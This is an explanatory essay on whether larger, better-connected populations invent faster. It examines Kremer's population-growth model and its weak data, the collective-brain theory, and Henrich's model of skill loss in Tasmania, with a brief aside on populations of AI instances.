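# Population size, connectedness and the pace of invention as causes of technological gaps

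## Why a larger population might have better technology

A technological gap is a difference in what two groups can make or do. Some of the widest gaps in history became apparent from about 1500, when European ships reached peoples who had lived apart from Eurasia for thousands of years. By then, according to Diamond (1997) in *Why Did Human History Unfold Differently On Different Continents*, states and empires with iron tools covered much of Eurasia and North Africa. The Inca and Aztec empires used stone tools and were just starting to experiment with bronze. In Australia, New Guinea and the Pacific islands, everyone still farmed or foraged with stone tools. Yet around 11,000 BC, at the end of the last Ice Age, every human group had lived by hunting and gathering with stone tools.

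Diamond, a physiologist and biogeographer, attributes technological gaps mainly to differences in plants and animals. Eurasia had more wild species that people could domesticate, and because it stretches from east to west, crops and livestock could spread a long way without leaving the climate that suited them. Farming then fed populations ten to a hundred times denser than foraging could. He adds that Australia's people were isolated and numbered only about 300,000. Other researchers give much more weight to the number of people and the links between them. They argue that large, well-connected populations invent more and forget less, so isolated groups come to differ in technology even if they start at the same level and their members are equally clever.

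The question now applies to artificial intelligence too. A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once, called AI instances, and can add more as fast as it finds the computing power. If larger populations of people invent faster, larger populations of AI instances might too, and whoever runs the most could gain a growing lead over everyone else.

### Nonrivalry

The economic argument starts from nonrivalry, which means that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. In *Paul Romer*, a review of the work of the economist who put the concept at the centre of growth theory, Jones (2019) explains it with oral rehydration therapy. Millions of children in poor countries used to die of diarrhoea, partly because parents withheld fluids and the children became dehydrated. The cure is a recipe for dissolving a few cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar in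 water in the right proportions. Only one family can use a given packet of salts, but any number can use the recipe.

Output, Y, depends on the stock of ideas, A, and on X, which stands for workers, machines, materials and everything else that can serve only one use at a time: Y = F(A, X). A firm that wants to double its output can build a second, identical factory and run it from the same designs, so F(A, 2X) = 2Y. If the stock of ideas doubles as well, output more than doubles: F(2A, 2X) > 2Y. Jones argues that income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per head. A new piece of software can make any number of workers more productive, while one more computer helps only one. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, adds that inventing something costs the same however many people use it, a point he credits to Kenneth Arrow and Paul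 Romer. So if two populations put the same share of their effort into invention, and their inventors are equally productive, the larger population gets more inventions, and all its members can use every one.

An idea is easier to share than the skill needed to use it. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) gives the example of scientists who must learn a chip design before a factory can use it. Two teams can apply the same design at the same time, but one scientist cannot work for both. Ideas survive only in people's memories, habits and records, which somebody has to keep renewing.

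### More inventors, less forgetting, more combinations

The argument that larger populations invent more goes back at least to 1682, when William Petty, an English writer on taxation, remarked that an ingenious person is more likely to turn up among four million people than among four hundred. If one person in a million comes up with a certain invention in their lifetime, the chance that anyone in a given generation does so is about 0.4 per cent among 4,000 people and about 98 per cent among four million. But four million people would on average produce four inventors of the same thing, and three of them would add nothing. Kremer allows for this duplication. He also allows for an opposite effect suggested by the economist Simon Kuznets, that people in larger populations may invent more per head because they have more intellectual contact and can specialise.

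A larger population is also less likely to lose the technology it already has. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger argue in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (2009) that small isolated societies rarely invent and tend to lose complex technology, either by chance or because learners pick it up incompletely. If only four people in each generation practise a skill, and each has a 30 per cent chance of dying without having taught anyone, all four will fail together less than once in a hundred generations. But over 300 generations, or about 7,500 years, the chance of losing the skill at some point is above 90 per cent. With forty practitioners, the risk is negligible over the whole of human history. This calculation is artificial, since the forty might all live in one town and die in one epidemic. Large societies do lose technology, and Jones mentions concrete, which the Romans had and later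 builders had to reinvent.

Most new things are combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of things to combine. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. The number of longer recipes grows much faster still. Twenty steps or ingredients can go in about 10¹⁸ different orders, and according to *Growth and Ideas*, someone who had tried a new order every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. Nearly all the orders would be worthless. But a missing element rules out everything that needs it. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) points out that the wheel arose only in Eurasia, and with it wheelbarrows, pulleys and mills. Australians never worked out how to store energy in elastic materials, so they had no bows, spring traps or string instruments.

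Anthropologists call this process cumulative cultural evolution. Over generations, people copy and improve on one another's skills and tools, building up more than one person could invent. Because the process depends on people learning from one another, the population size that matters is the effective population, the number of people who learn from one another about a skill. This can be much smaller than the census count. For most skills, a million people split evenly among a thousand valleys that never trade or intermarry amount to a thousand populations of a thousand. Connectedness means how often, and between whom, knowledge passes within and between groups. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the group that invented it to others.

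### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich, who study cultural evolution, combine these ideas in a theory of where inventions come from. They call a population whose members learn from one another, and so invent jointly, a collective brain. They argue that an invention does not depend on any particular genius, just as a thought does not depend on any particular neuron. Their theory opposes the belief that a few gifted people invent things and everyone else adopts them.

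They name three sources of innovation, which are luck, the recombination of existing ideas, and small improvements. Luck led to the microwave oven, after Percy Spencer noticed that microwaves from a radar had melted the chocolate in his pocket. Charles Goodyear let rubber touch a hot stove and found that it grew tougher instead of melting. He recognized the value of the accident because an earlier encounter with a rubber company had taught him what was wrong with ordinary rubber. Their evidence for recombination is that several people often make the same discovery at nearly the same time. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus on population and Robert Chambers on natural history and travelling among islands. The incandescent lamp is an example of small improvements, since at least 22 people had made one before Edison and Swan got the credit.

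Muthukrishna and Henrich concede that they are arguing from examples and that nobody has analysed a random set of innovations. This weakness is greatest for luck, because people are more likely to remember a melted chocolate bar than a year of routine trials. Simultaneous discovery is firmer evidence that the ingredients of an invention matter more than the individual inventor. It is also evidence that inventors duplicate one another's work, which makes extra inventors less useful than their number suggests.

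In their account, the pace of invention depends on sociality, transmission fidelity and variance. Sociality covers both the size of a population and how closely its members are linked. If learners each copy the best basket-maker they can find, most end up somewhat worse than the person they copy, and the average shortfall is the transmission loss. A few end up better, through luck or some trick of their own. A thousand learners probably include someone like that, while ten may not, and the next generation copies that person. Joseph Henrich had earlier used an equation based on this reasoning to explain the simple tools of Tasmania.

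Transmission fidelity is how accurately learners copy. Teaching, a longer childhood, writing and print all raise it, as does anything that makes the steps of a craft easier to remember. Variance is the spread of results around the average. Most departures from a good model are mistakes, but if learners choose whom to copy, the population keeps the rare improvement and drops the rest. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a comparison of 68 countries in which those with a wider spread of values and beliefs innovated more. Countries differ in many other ways, so that correlation is weak support.

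Sociality, fidelity and variance also affect one another. If a task is so simple that everyone copies it perfectly, having more people to copy from makes no difference. And close contact can reduce variance, because everybody ends up copying the same few successes. For this reason, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) treat size and connectedness differently in *What Makes Us Smart?*, a later statement of the theory. They argue that more people are generally better, but that connectedness has a best level, beyond which a population settles on a mediocre solution before the alternatives have had the years of improvement they need. Their example is the electric car, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900 and all but vanished after Henry Ford brought out the Model T in 1908. That example is open to doubt, because the batteries of the day might have held the electric car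 back in any case. In their 2016 article, they judged that real societies are still far less connected than the best level, so more contact would normally help.

The 2023 version also includes cognitive diversity, meaning differences in knowledge and ways of thinking, alongside size, connectedness and transmission. Some of the evidence comes from a study by Winkler and colleagues of American patents and census records from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger where surnames, which the researchers used as a sign of varied backgrounds, were more diverse. Inventive people may have moved to these counties, so the researchers also compared people with the same surname in different counties. Those in the more diverse counties patented more. This comparison removes some differences in family background, but the more inventive people with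 a given surname may still have been the ones who moved. To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers also used immigration that depended on accidents such as famines abroad and railway routes.

### Unequal rates and lasting gaps

None of this yet explains why one society should stay behind another. Suppose that people on a mainland make ten useful inventions a century and people on an island make one. With no contact, the mainland is 90 inventions ahead after a thousand years, and the gap is still growing. If each society instead copies the other's inventions after a hundred years, the mainland is never more than about nine ahead, although it still invents ten times as fast. A delay in copying leaves a constant gap, equal to the difference in rates multiplied by the delay. For the gap to keep widening at steady rates of invention, something has to block copying altogether or keep lengthening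 the delay.

Kremer expects more populous regions to advance faster when the regions have no contact with each other. He sees no reason to expect this of countries as long as technology can diffuse between them, even after a very long lag. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but was far richer. Most of the technology Belgium used had been invented elsewhere, and Belgium had the education and institutions to use it.

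Open water is the most obvious barrier to diffusion, but there are others. Diamond's argument about the shape of continents is partly about diffusion. Turkeys never spread from Mexico to the Andes, nor llamas from the Andes to Mexico, because the climates in between did not suit them. Secrecy, patents and a lack of schooling can also hold an idea back. Julian Simon, in *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter of *The Ultimate Resource*, observes that Indian libraries also hold the knowledge behind American productivity, but that it is of little use to people without the education to apply it.

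Simon considers the objection that if numbers matter so much, China and India should have been the first to industrialise. Part of his answer is poverty, which limits how many people a country can educate. For the longer history he relies on David Hume, who held that learning prospers among neighbouring independent states that trade with each other, and stalls in a single large empire where one authority can stop it. This answer is sensible, but it concedes that institutions can outweigh a very large difference in numbers, at least for some centuries. It also fits the later finding that too much uniformity can harm a population, since Hume's Europe was divided but still in contact.

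### Earlier thinkers and the direction of cause

Modern theories draw on the work of four writers. Thomas Malthus held that population grows until it presses on the food supply, so the available technology limits how many people can live. Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that population pressure pushes people to adopt new methods of production. Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Simon began as a pessimist about population growth, according to the online economics library Econlib, but came to see human skill and imagination as the ultimate scarce resource. Economists still weigh the same opposing effects, which *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) describes as more people having to share limited natural resources but also innovating more.

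Malthus's argument makes the others hard to test. Better technology feeds more people, so populous societies would tend to have advanced technology even if population size had no effect on invention. Populations also respond quickly to better technology. Richerson and colleagues calculate that a people starting at one per cent of what its land can support, and growing at up to one per cent a year, will reach 99 per cent of that limit in about 920 years. For most of prehistory that is a short time, so a society's population at any date mostly reflects its technology at that date. Testing whether larger populations cause more invention therefore requires societies whose starting populations differed for some reason other than their technology, and which then had no chance to copy from one another.

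## Five land masses separated by rising seas: Kremer's model

The end of the last Ice Age nearly provided such a test. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges. Almost all contact ceased between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. People in all five places had similar tools but very different amounts of land. If a square kilometre fed about the same number of foragers in each place, the five populations differed in size for a reason unrelated to technology. Kremer compared their technology in 1500, just after Columbus had reconnected the two largest land masses. He also tested his model on estimates of world population going back a million years.

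### The model

Kremer starts with an equation for output, Y, in which A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land:

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so extra workers on the same land raise total output but lower output per person. If land is fixed at one unit, income per person is y = A p^(α−1).

He then adds Malthus's assumption. Population grows when income is above a subsistence level, ȳ, and shrinks when income is below it. In the simple version this happens at once, so income is always ȳ, and population is whatever the technology can support:

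p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the exponent 1/(1−α) is three, so doubling A supports eight times as many people at the same standard of living.

The last assumption is about invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. The growth rate of technology is then g, research productivity per person, multiplied by population. Because population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, its growth rate also depends on its size:

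growth rate of A = g p

growth rate of p = [g/(1−α)] p

A population twice as large therefore has twice the growth rate. In Kremer's model, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas a population growing at a constant rate always takes the same time to double. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. The endless series of doublings adds up to 2,000 years, at which point the model's population becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

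In 1960 the electrical engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and announced, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer avoids this result by dropping the assumption that population adjusts immediately. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income rises above subsistence, and at high incomes people choose smaller families. He therefore expects the simple equation to describe most of history, but not recent decades.

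Some separate evidence supports the Malthusian half of the model. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Countries where farming began earlier, because they had more wild species to domesticate, had denser populations but not detectably higher incomes.

### A million years of population growth

Kremer's population series runs from 125,000 people in one million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500 and 5.3 billion in 1990. He used world totals because inventions such as fire, iron tools and tame dogs had time to spread between regions over such long periods. For each of 37 periods, he compared the population at the start with its growth rate until the next date. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, population size and growth rate would show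 no relationship. Instead, each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates.

Kremer repeated the test on world population estimates by three other scholars, Edward Deevey, Colin Clark and John Durand, and on separate figures for Europe, China and India since 200 BC.

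| Population data | Periods | Extra growth per extra billion people (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| World, main series | 37 | 0.52 |
| World, Deevey | 10 | 0.52 |
| World, Clark | 18 | 0.50 |
| World, Durand | 5 | 0.82 |
| Europe | 22 | 1.55 |
| China | 22 | 1.21 |
| India | 22 | 4.08 |

Doubling times make the fit easier to judge. If annual growth rises by 0.52 percentage points per billion people, world population should take about 950 years to go from 100 to 200 million, and in the main series it took about 1,100. The rise from two to four billion should take 48 years, and it took about 43. But the equation predicts far too little growth among the first farmers. Five million people should have needed about 19,000 years to double, while the series goes from 5 million in 5000 BC to 14 million in 3000 BC. In *Population and Technology*, a draft he calls very preliminary, Birchenall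 (2007) points out that growth ran ahead of the hyperbolic trend until 200 BC and then slowed until 1500. The close overall fit comes mostly from the last two centuries, when growth rates were far higher than before.

When Birchenall left out everything after 1400, he found no strong relationship between population and its growth. A curve fitted to the data up to 1500 would put world population in 2000 at less than a billion. He adds that three constant growth rates fit the record very well: 0.0004 per cent a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05 per cent until 300 years ago and 0.7 per cent since. If that is right, the growth rate jumped a few times, perhaps because of farming and industry, and between jumps it did not depend on the number of people.

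Kremer had partly answered this in advance. His series includes the Mongol conquests, during which China's population fell from 115 to 86 million, and the Black Death, which killed a third of Europeans. He acknowledges that the relationship loses statistical significance in those centuries if every period counts equally, so 1400 is the least favourable end date for his argument. If longer periods get more weight, which makes sense because short-term shocks average out over them, he finds the relationship significant at every date after 4000 BC. It also appears in the Indian figures by 1600 and in the Chinese ones by 1750, before industry affected either population. This is a fair defence against the charge that his result depends entirely on modern growth, though it does not rule out a few large jumps.

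Another possible explanation is that technology speeds up its own growth, regardless of population size. Kremer calculates that for this alone to produce the historical pattern, each doubling of the level of technology would have to make its growth rate about eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that amount. He also tried a more general equation from Charles Jones, in which further advances can become harder to make, and still found population growth roughly proportional to population.

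The simple model also assumes that research productivity per person stayed constant for a million years. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, objects that the series starts with *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about 900 cubic centimetres, compared with 1,350 for modern humans. People probably became more inventive as well as more numerous. But this cannot explain the pattern in recent millennia, and Kremer gets nearly the same slope, 0.54, from the data after 200 BC alone.

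### Where the population figures come from

Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), but nobody had counted most of these people. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) examined McEvedy and Jones's methods and concluded that they were guessing for most countries before 1500. They admitted this in places. They wrote that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, yet they printed figures for it. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran at every date before 1900, and in 35 per cent of the countries they covered, their figures double between the years 1 and 1000. They preferred their world total for the year 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they believed in.

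Kremer offers two replies to worries about the data. First, he argues that random errors bias the results against his model. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth from that date to the next will look too fast, so small populations will seem to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Second, if McEvedy and Jones filled gaps by assuming a constant growth rate, they made the relationship he was looking for harder to find. Guinnane's evidence partly supports this second reply, because a constant growth rate produces an exponential curve, the alternative that Kremer's model is meant to improve on.

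The first reply is weaker because McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations much more coarsely than small ones, so their errors depend on population size, as Guinnane points out. Kremer's check against other data sets is also less reassuring than it looks. McEvedy and Jones said that they had kept their world totals close to earlier estimates, so several similar series may contain the same guesses. For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer used estimates by Deevey, who later described his treatment as "not very professional". According to Birchenall, Deevey assumed that both the area people occupied and their density within it had kept rising for a million years. Those assumptions produce accelerating growth by themselves.

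Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a decades-old book. He also examined newer archaeological data sets, some of which use radiocarbon dates to track population. He found almost no evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily before the industrial era, and he thought it at least as likely that there was a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution.

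The older population figures in Kremer's series are weak evidence, because changing one of them can reverse the trend in growth. In the series, population grew by about 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.061 per cent a year from then until 1500, so growth sped up. If 255 million people were alive in the year 1, rather than 170 million, the rates were 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, so growth slowed down. An error of that size is entirely possible.

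One commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that discarding them removes evidence against steady acceleration as well as evidence for it. The commenter added that growth did accelerate after 1500, when the data are better, and that a theory of several separate jumps needs more assumptions than a theory of one continuous process. But the acceleration after 1500 could have had many causes, including better science, wider trade and new crops. The time series is compatible with Kremer's model, but the data are too poor to show that population size drove invention.

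### The five land masses in 1500

The comparison of the separated regions depends less on these guesses, because it is based on technology that Europeans saw or archaeologists have dug up. Kremer ranked the Old World first in technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even some mainland Australian tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost some of their ancestors' skills. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. This ranking matches the order of the regions by land area.

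The last column of the table gives the densities that Kremer's model produces.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population about 1500 (million) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
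| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |

(Kremer's own table makes Flinders Island ten times larger, apparently by a slip, since his text puts it at about 680 square kilometres.)

Kremer argues that if land area had nothing to do with technology, the chance that the four inhabited regions would rank in the same order on both was 1 in 24, because four regions can be ordered in 24 ways. With Flinders Island included, there are 120 possible orders and the chance falls to 1 in 120.

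Those odds overstate the evidence. Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island had been a single land mass, with related peoples who used similar tools, so they are not three independent cases. The ranking was also common knowledge before Kremer proposed his explanation. And the calculation works equally well for anything else that increases with land area, such as the number of wild species, the range of climates or the number of separate societies. The number of societies matters because Kremer judges each region by its most advanced peoples, although the Old World in 1500 also contained many hunter-gatherers. A region with more societies has more chances to include an advanced one.

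Population density is a second measure of technology in the model, because better technology supports more people on the same land. Tasmania may have been more densely populated than mainland Australia, which would not fit the model. Kremer replies that more than half of Australia is desert with less than 30 centimetres of rain a year, while most of Tasmania has a fairly good climate, so Tasmania probably had fewer people than Australia relative to the quality of its land. This is reasonable, but if land quality can explain Tasmania's density, it might also explain the Old World's success.

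Later estimates put some of these densities much higher. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) estimate that about 60 million people lived in the Americas before the population collapsed after 1492. They combined published estimates to reach this figure, as they explain in The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019). That is about 1.6 people per square kilometre, more than four times Kremer's figure. Many earlier scholars had relied on colonial records made after epidemics had already killed much of the population.

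The same problem affects Australia. The Australian Bureau of Statistics considers no estimate for the time before European settlement accurate, and lists figures from 300,000 to over a million. A more recent review, *Large size of the Australian Indigenous population prior to its massive decline*, gives a median of 2.51 million, or 0.33 people per square kilometre. Kremer was right that higher estimates would not change the order of the regions. The densities are now about 4.9 for the Old World, 1.6 for the Americas and 0.33 for Australia, which is clearly above Tasmania unless the Tasmanian figure is also far too low. But the gap between the Old World and the Americas shrinks from about thirteenfold to threefold.

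### A prediction that depends on one constant

To get the predicted densities, Kremer solved the growth equation for population over time and divided by land area. If d(0) is the density when contact ended and d(t) is the density t years later, then:

1/d(t) = 1/d(0) − [g/(1−α)] t T

All regions start with the same density and research productivity per person, so they differ only in land area, T. A larger T increases the amount subtracted on the right side of the equation, which makes 1/d(t) smaller and the density higher.

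Kremer set d(0) at 0.0307 people per square kilometre, which is 4 million people spread evenly over all the land, so 1/d(0) is 32.54. For the Old World in 1500, 1/d(t) has to be 1/4.85, or about 0.21, so the amount subtracted must be about 32.34. With 11,500 years and 84 million square kilometres, that requires g/(1−α) to be 0.0335 per billion people. The same constant gives the other regions' densities. For the Americas, the amount subtracted is 14.80, which leaves 1/d(t) at 17.74, a density of 0.056 people per square kilometre.

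Since Kremer chose the constant to reproduce the Old World's density, only the other regions test the model. It correctly predicts that extra land makes little difference to density among small regions and a huge difference among large ones. In Kremer's data, mainland Australia has over 100 times as much land as Tasmania but a density of the same order, whereas the Old World has 11 times Australia's land and over 150 times its density. But the Americas had 0.36 people per square kilometre on Kremer's figures, which is over six times the prediction, and about 28 times if 60 million people lived there. Kremer also counted Australia as a success because its density barely rose above its starting level, but the increase was about tenfold if the continent had 2.5 million people.

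The Old World result depends on the small difference between 32.54 and 32.34, so a tiny change in the second number has a large effect. If the constant is 1 per cent higher, the subtracted amount is 32.66, which exceeds 32.54, and the Old World's density becomes infinite in about 1459. If the constant is 1 per cent lower, the density in 1500 is about 1.9 people per square kilometre instead of 4.85. Even with Kremer's own constant, the density becomes infinite in about 1573. Nobody knows the population in 10,000 BC, the date when contact ended or the quality of the land to within 1 per cent, so the formula cannot give a meaningful figure for the Old World.

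Kremer's two tests also give different values for the constant. His world population data imply about 0.0052, less than a sixth of the 0.0335 he needs here. With the lower value, the Old World would have had only 0.036 people per square kilometre in 1500, or about 3 million people altogether.

Kremer acknowledges the disagreement and the poor prediction for the Americas, and suggests several causes. The population in 10,000 BC may have been nearer 10 million than 4 million. Using that figure and treating the whole world as a single connected population lowers the constant to 0.0085. If Africa south of the Sahara also counts as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2. These changes help, but he made them after seeing where the model failed, and 0.2 is still an eighth of the density implied by Koch and colleagues' estimate. Kremer called the assumptions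 behind the exercise heroic. His main evidence is the ranking of the regions, and the formula adds little to it.

### Crops, animals and the Sahara

Land area could be a proxy for other advantages. The Old World had the most land, but it also had the crops, animals and east–west shape that Diamond credits for its lead. With so few regions, no statistical method can separate the effect of more people from that of better plants and animals. The two explanations also overlap, since better crops feed more people, who may then invent more. Kremer's model describes that feedback, but in his test every region begins with equally good land, so only a larger area gives a region an advantage.

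Birchenall argues that Africa south of the Sahara is a better comparison than Eurasia for finding out what isolation did to the Americas, because it resembles them in other ways and Eurasia does not. Both regions stretch from north to south across the equator and had few plants and animals suitable for farming. Farming began independently in both at about the same time. The Sahara restricted Africa's contact with Eurasia, especially after about 4000 BC, when the desert became harsher. According to Birchenall, Africa's farming population was larger than that of the Americas and grew faster. But the region had no large cities by 1500, while Teotihuacán in Mexico was one of the ten largest cities in the world in AD 400.

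If he is right, this is evidence against Kremer, but the comparison has weaknesses. Cities are only one sign of technology, and many African societies smelted iron long before 1500, while no society in the Americas did. The claim about population is also uncertain, because it would require sub-Saharan Africa to have had more than the 60 million people who may have lived in the Americas.

Birchenall also uses genetics to study the period before farming. Large populations keep more genetic diversity, and estimates based on this put 73 of every 100 people in Africa, 18 in Europe and 9 in East Asia. Farming nevertheless began later in Africa than in the other places where people invented it. But genetic diversity also builds up with time, as Birchenall acknowledges, and Africa has the oldest human population. We also can't tell from genes how many of those people learned from one another, and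 African foragers scattered over a continent might have formed many small effective populations.

Kremer treats the Sahara inconsistently. He includes all of Africa in the Old World because some contact crossed the desert, but he attributes the model's poor fit for the Americas partly to that contact being extremely limited. If Africa south of the Sahara were a separate region, it would be third by land area, after the Americas, so his ranking would also put it third in technology. Its ironworking would be inconsistent with that position, although its lack of large cities would fit.

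### China, India and countries in contact

Simon thought poverty was partly why China and India did not industrialise first. Kremer turns this idea into a condition in his model by letting each person's research productivity depend on income raised to some power, δ. With technology and land fixed, extra people lower income, so they add potential inventors but make each one less productive. Total invention then varies with p^(1−δ(1−α)), where p is population, and falls as population rises only if δ is greater than 1/(1−α).

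Kremer takes one-third as a generous estimate of 1−α, land's share of output. More people would then reduce invention only if δ were above three, meaning that research productivity rose faster than the cube of income. If population doubles, income per person falls by about 21 per cent. When research productivity is proportional to income, twice as many people, each 79 per cent as productive, still invent 59 per cent more in total. If machines and other capital also adjust, the threshold for δ could be as high as seven.

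So within the model, crowding alone is unlikely to make a large country less inventive than a small one, though it is possible. Countries also differ in customs about family size, which affect income, and in institutions, which affect research directly. Kremer accepts that these differences can outweigh population in comparisons between countries or over short periods. He expects the effect of population to show over thousands of years, because better technology made populations grow while income per person stayed about the same. This answer is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever a populous country lags behind, one can say that its research productivity was low.

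His other answer is that China, India and Europe were in contact, so the model does not predict that the largest of them would lead. When ideas can travel, as between Belgium and Zaire, a country's technology depends less on its own population than on the population of the whole network and how well the country can use what the others have invented.

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, found this pattern in military technology. They recorded which of 46 military technologies were present in 373 societies in 35 parts of the world, over almost 10,000 years. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes (the trade routes across Eurasia), and the spread of iron and cavalry all predicted an area's level of military technology a century later. The size and administrative sophistication of the individual state had no detectable effect. The result agrees with Kremer,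 but world population rose through most of the period, so its apparent effect could be due to other things that built up over time. The researchers also counted borrowed technologies, so their result does not show where people invented more.

Kremer thinks Britain and Japan, which were partly isolated, also fit the model. The sea cut Britain off from the continent around 5500 BC, and Britain fell behind in technology. Immigrants brought farming in about 4000 BC and metalworking in about 2300 BC, so Britain's small population did not have to invent either. Much later, Britain was the first country to industrialise. Rising seas also separated Japan from Asia, and immigrants later brought more advanced technology from Korea and China. The Japanese case is weaker because Kremer relied on an encyclopaedia for it and called Japan's prehistory murky. He also described Japan's early inhabitants as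 very primitive, but its foragers made some of the oldest pottery known, thousands of years before farming arrived.

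## Tasmania after it became an island: Henrich's model of lost skills

For about ten thousand years Tasmania, unlike Britain and Japan, had no neighbour close enough for new techniques to arrive. It is the smallest land mass in Kremer's comparison that still had people in 1500, and some archaeologists think its people, besides falling behind the mainland, stopped making things their ancestors had made. Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the cause was a shortage of learners. In his model, a population can be too small to keep its hardest skills. Much of the later work on population size and culture builds on that model or disputes it, and several researchers doubt that the Tasmanian evidence shows a loss of this kind at all.

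The Aboriginal people of Tasmania are the palawa, and the island is lutruwita in palawa kani, an Aboriginal language that does not capitalise names. The palawa arrived at least 40,000 years ago (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024, *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*). They could walk there from Australia until the sea covered the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, replacing it with a strait that is now about 200 kilometres wide. The next known contact with outsiders came in 1642, when the Dutch commander Abel Tasman landed briefly. The British settled officially in 1803. Within three decades, violence, disease and the loss of hunting grounds had killed most of the palawa, though their descendants live in Tasmania today. Some of the main written evidence about palawa tools, including the journals of the colonial official George Augustus Robinson,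 dates from the last years of that catastrophe.

### Bone tools, fish and clothing

According to Henrich, the palawa toolkit had about 24 items at European contact. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. People across the strait had almost all of the same tools plus hundreds of specialised ones, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets, sewn bark canoes and multi-pronged fishing spears.

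Henrich writes that the palawa had probably lost these things or had never developed them. For most of the list nobody knows which, so a short toolkit is not in itself evidence of loss. The evidence of change comes from excavations, many of them by the archaeologist Rhys Jones. People on the island made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, deposits from 7,000 years ago contain three stone tools for every bone one. The ratio rises to fifteen to one in deposits from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there are no bone tools, and colonial observers never mentioned any.

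Fish bones show a similar decline. They are common in deposits between 8,000 and 5,000 years old, when fish may have supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate, three times as much as wallabies did. By 3,800 years ago, fish bones had disappeared from sites all over the island, though the rest of the diet had changed little. Europeans later reported that the palawa were astonished to see them catch fish and refused to eat any. People at Bass Point, on the mainland, never stopped fishing.

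The evidence about clothing is less direct. The palawa wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease and ochre on their bodies, while people in southern Australia wrapped themselves in possum-skin cloaks. Wear marks on some of the old bone tools suggest that people made warm clothes with them, so the tools and the clothes may have disappeared together.

Stone tools became smaller and finer rather than declining, and their makers fetched stone from further away. Rhys Jones nevertheless described the island's history as a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects that idea. In his model, all people have the same mental abilities, so any group reduced to the same number of learners would lose the same skills.

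### A model of imperfect copying

Suppose that N people practise a skill, such as making fishing nets. In Henrich's model, everyone in the next generation copies the best net-maker, but most fall short. Their skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The peak of the curve lies a below the expert's level, and b measures how much the learners differ from one another. The long tail raises the average to 0.577b above the peak, so the average shortfall, or transmission loss, is a − 0.577b.

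The best of N people stands b ln N above the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm. Their pupils start from that level and lose a − 0.577b in the copying. From one generation to the next, then,

change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The first term always lowers skill and the second raises it. They balance when ln N = a/b − 0.577, which gives the critical number of learners:

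N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

The ratio a/b measures how hard a skill is to pass on, where a is how far learners usually fall short and b is how much their attempts vary. More variation makes it more likely that someone will hit on an improvement.

If a is eight times b for some skill, a single learner has about one chance in 3,000 of surpassing the expert. The chance that at least one learner does so is 74 per cent among 4,000 learners and 28 per cent among 1,000. The critical number is about 1,670 learners, so average skill rises by 0.87b a generation with 4,000 learners and falls by 0.52b with 1,000.

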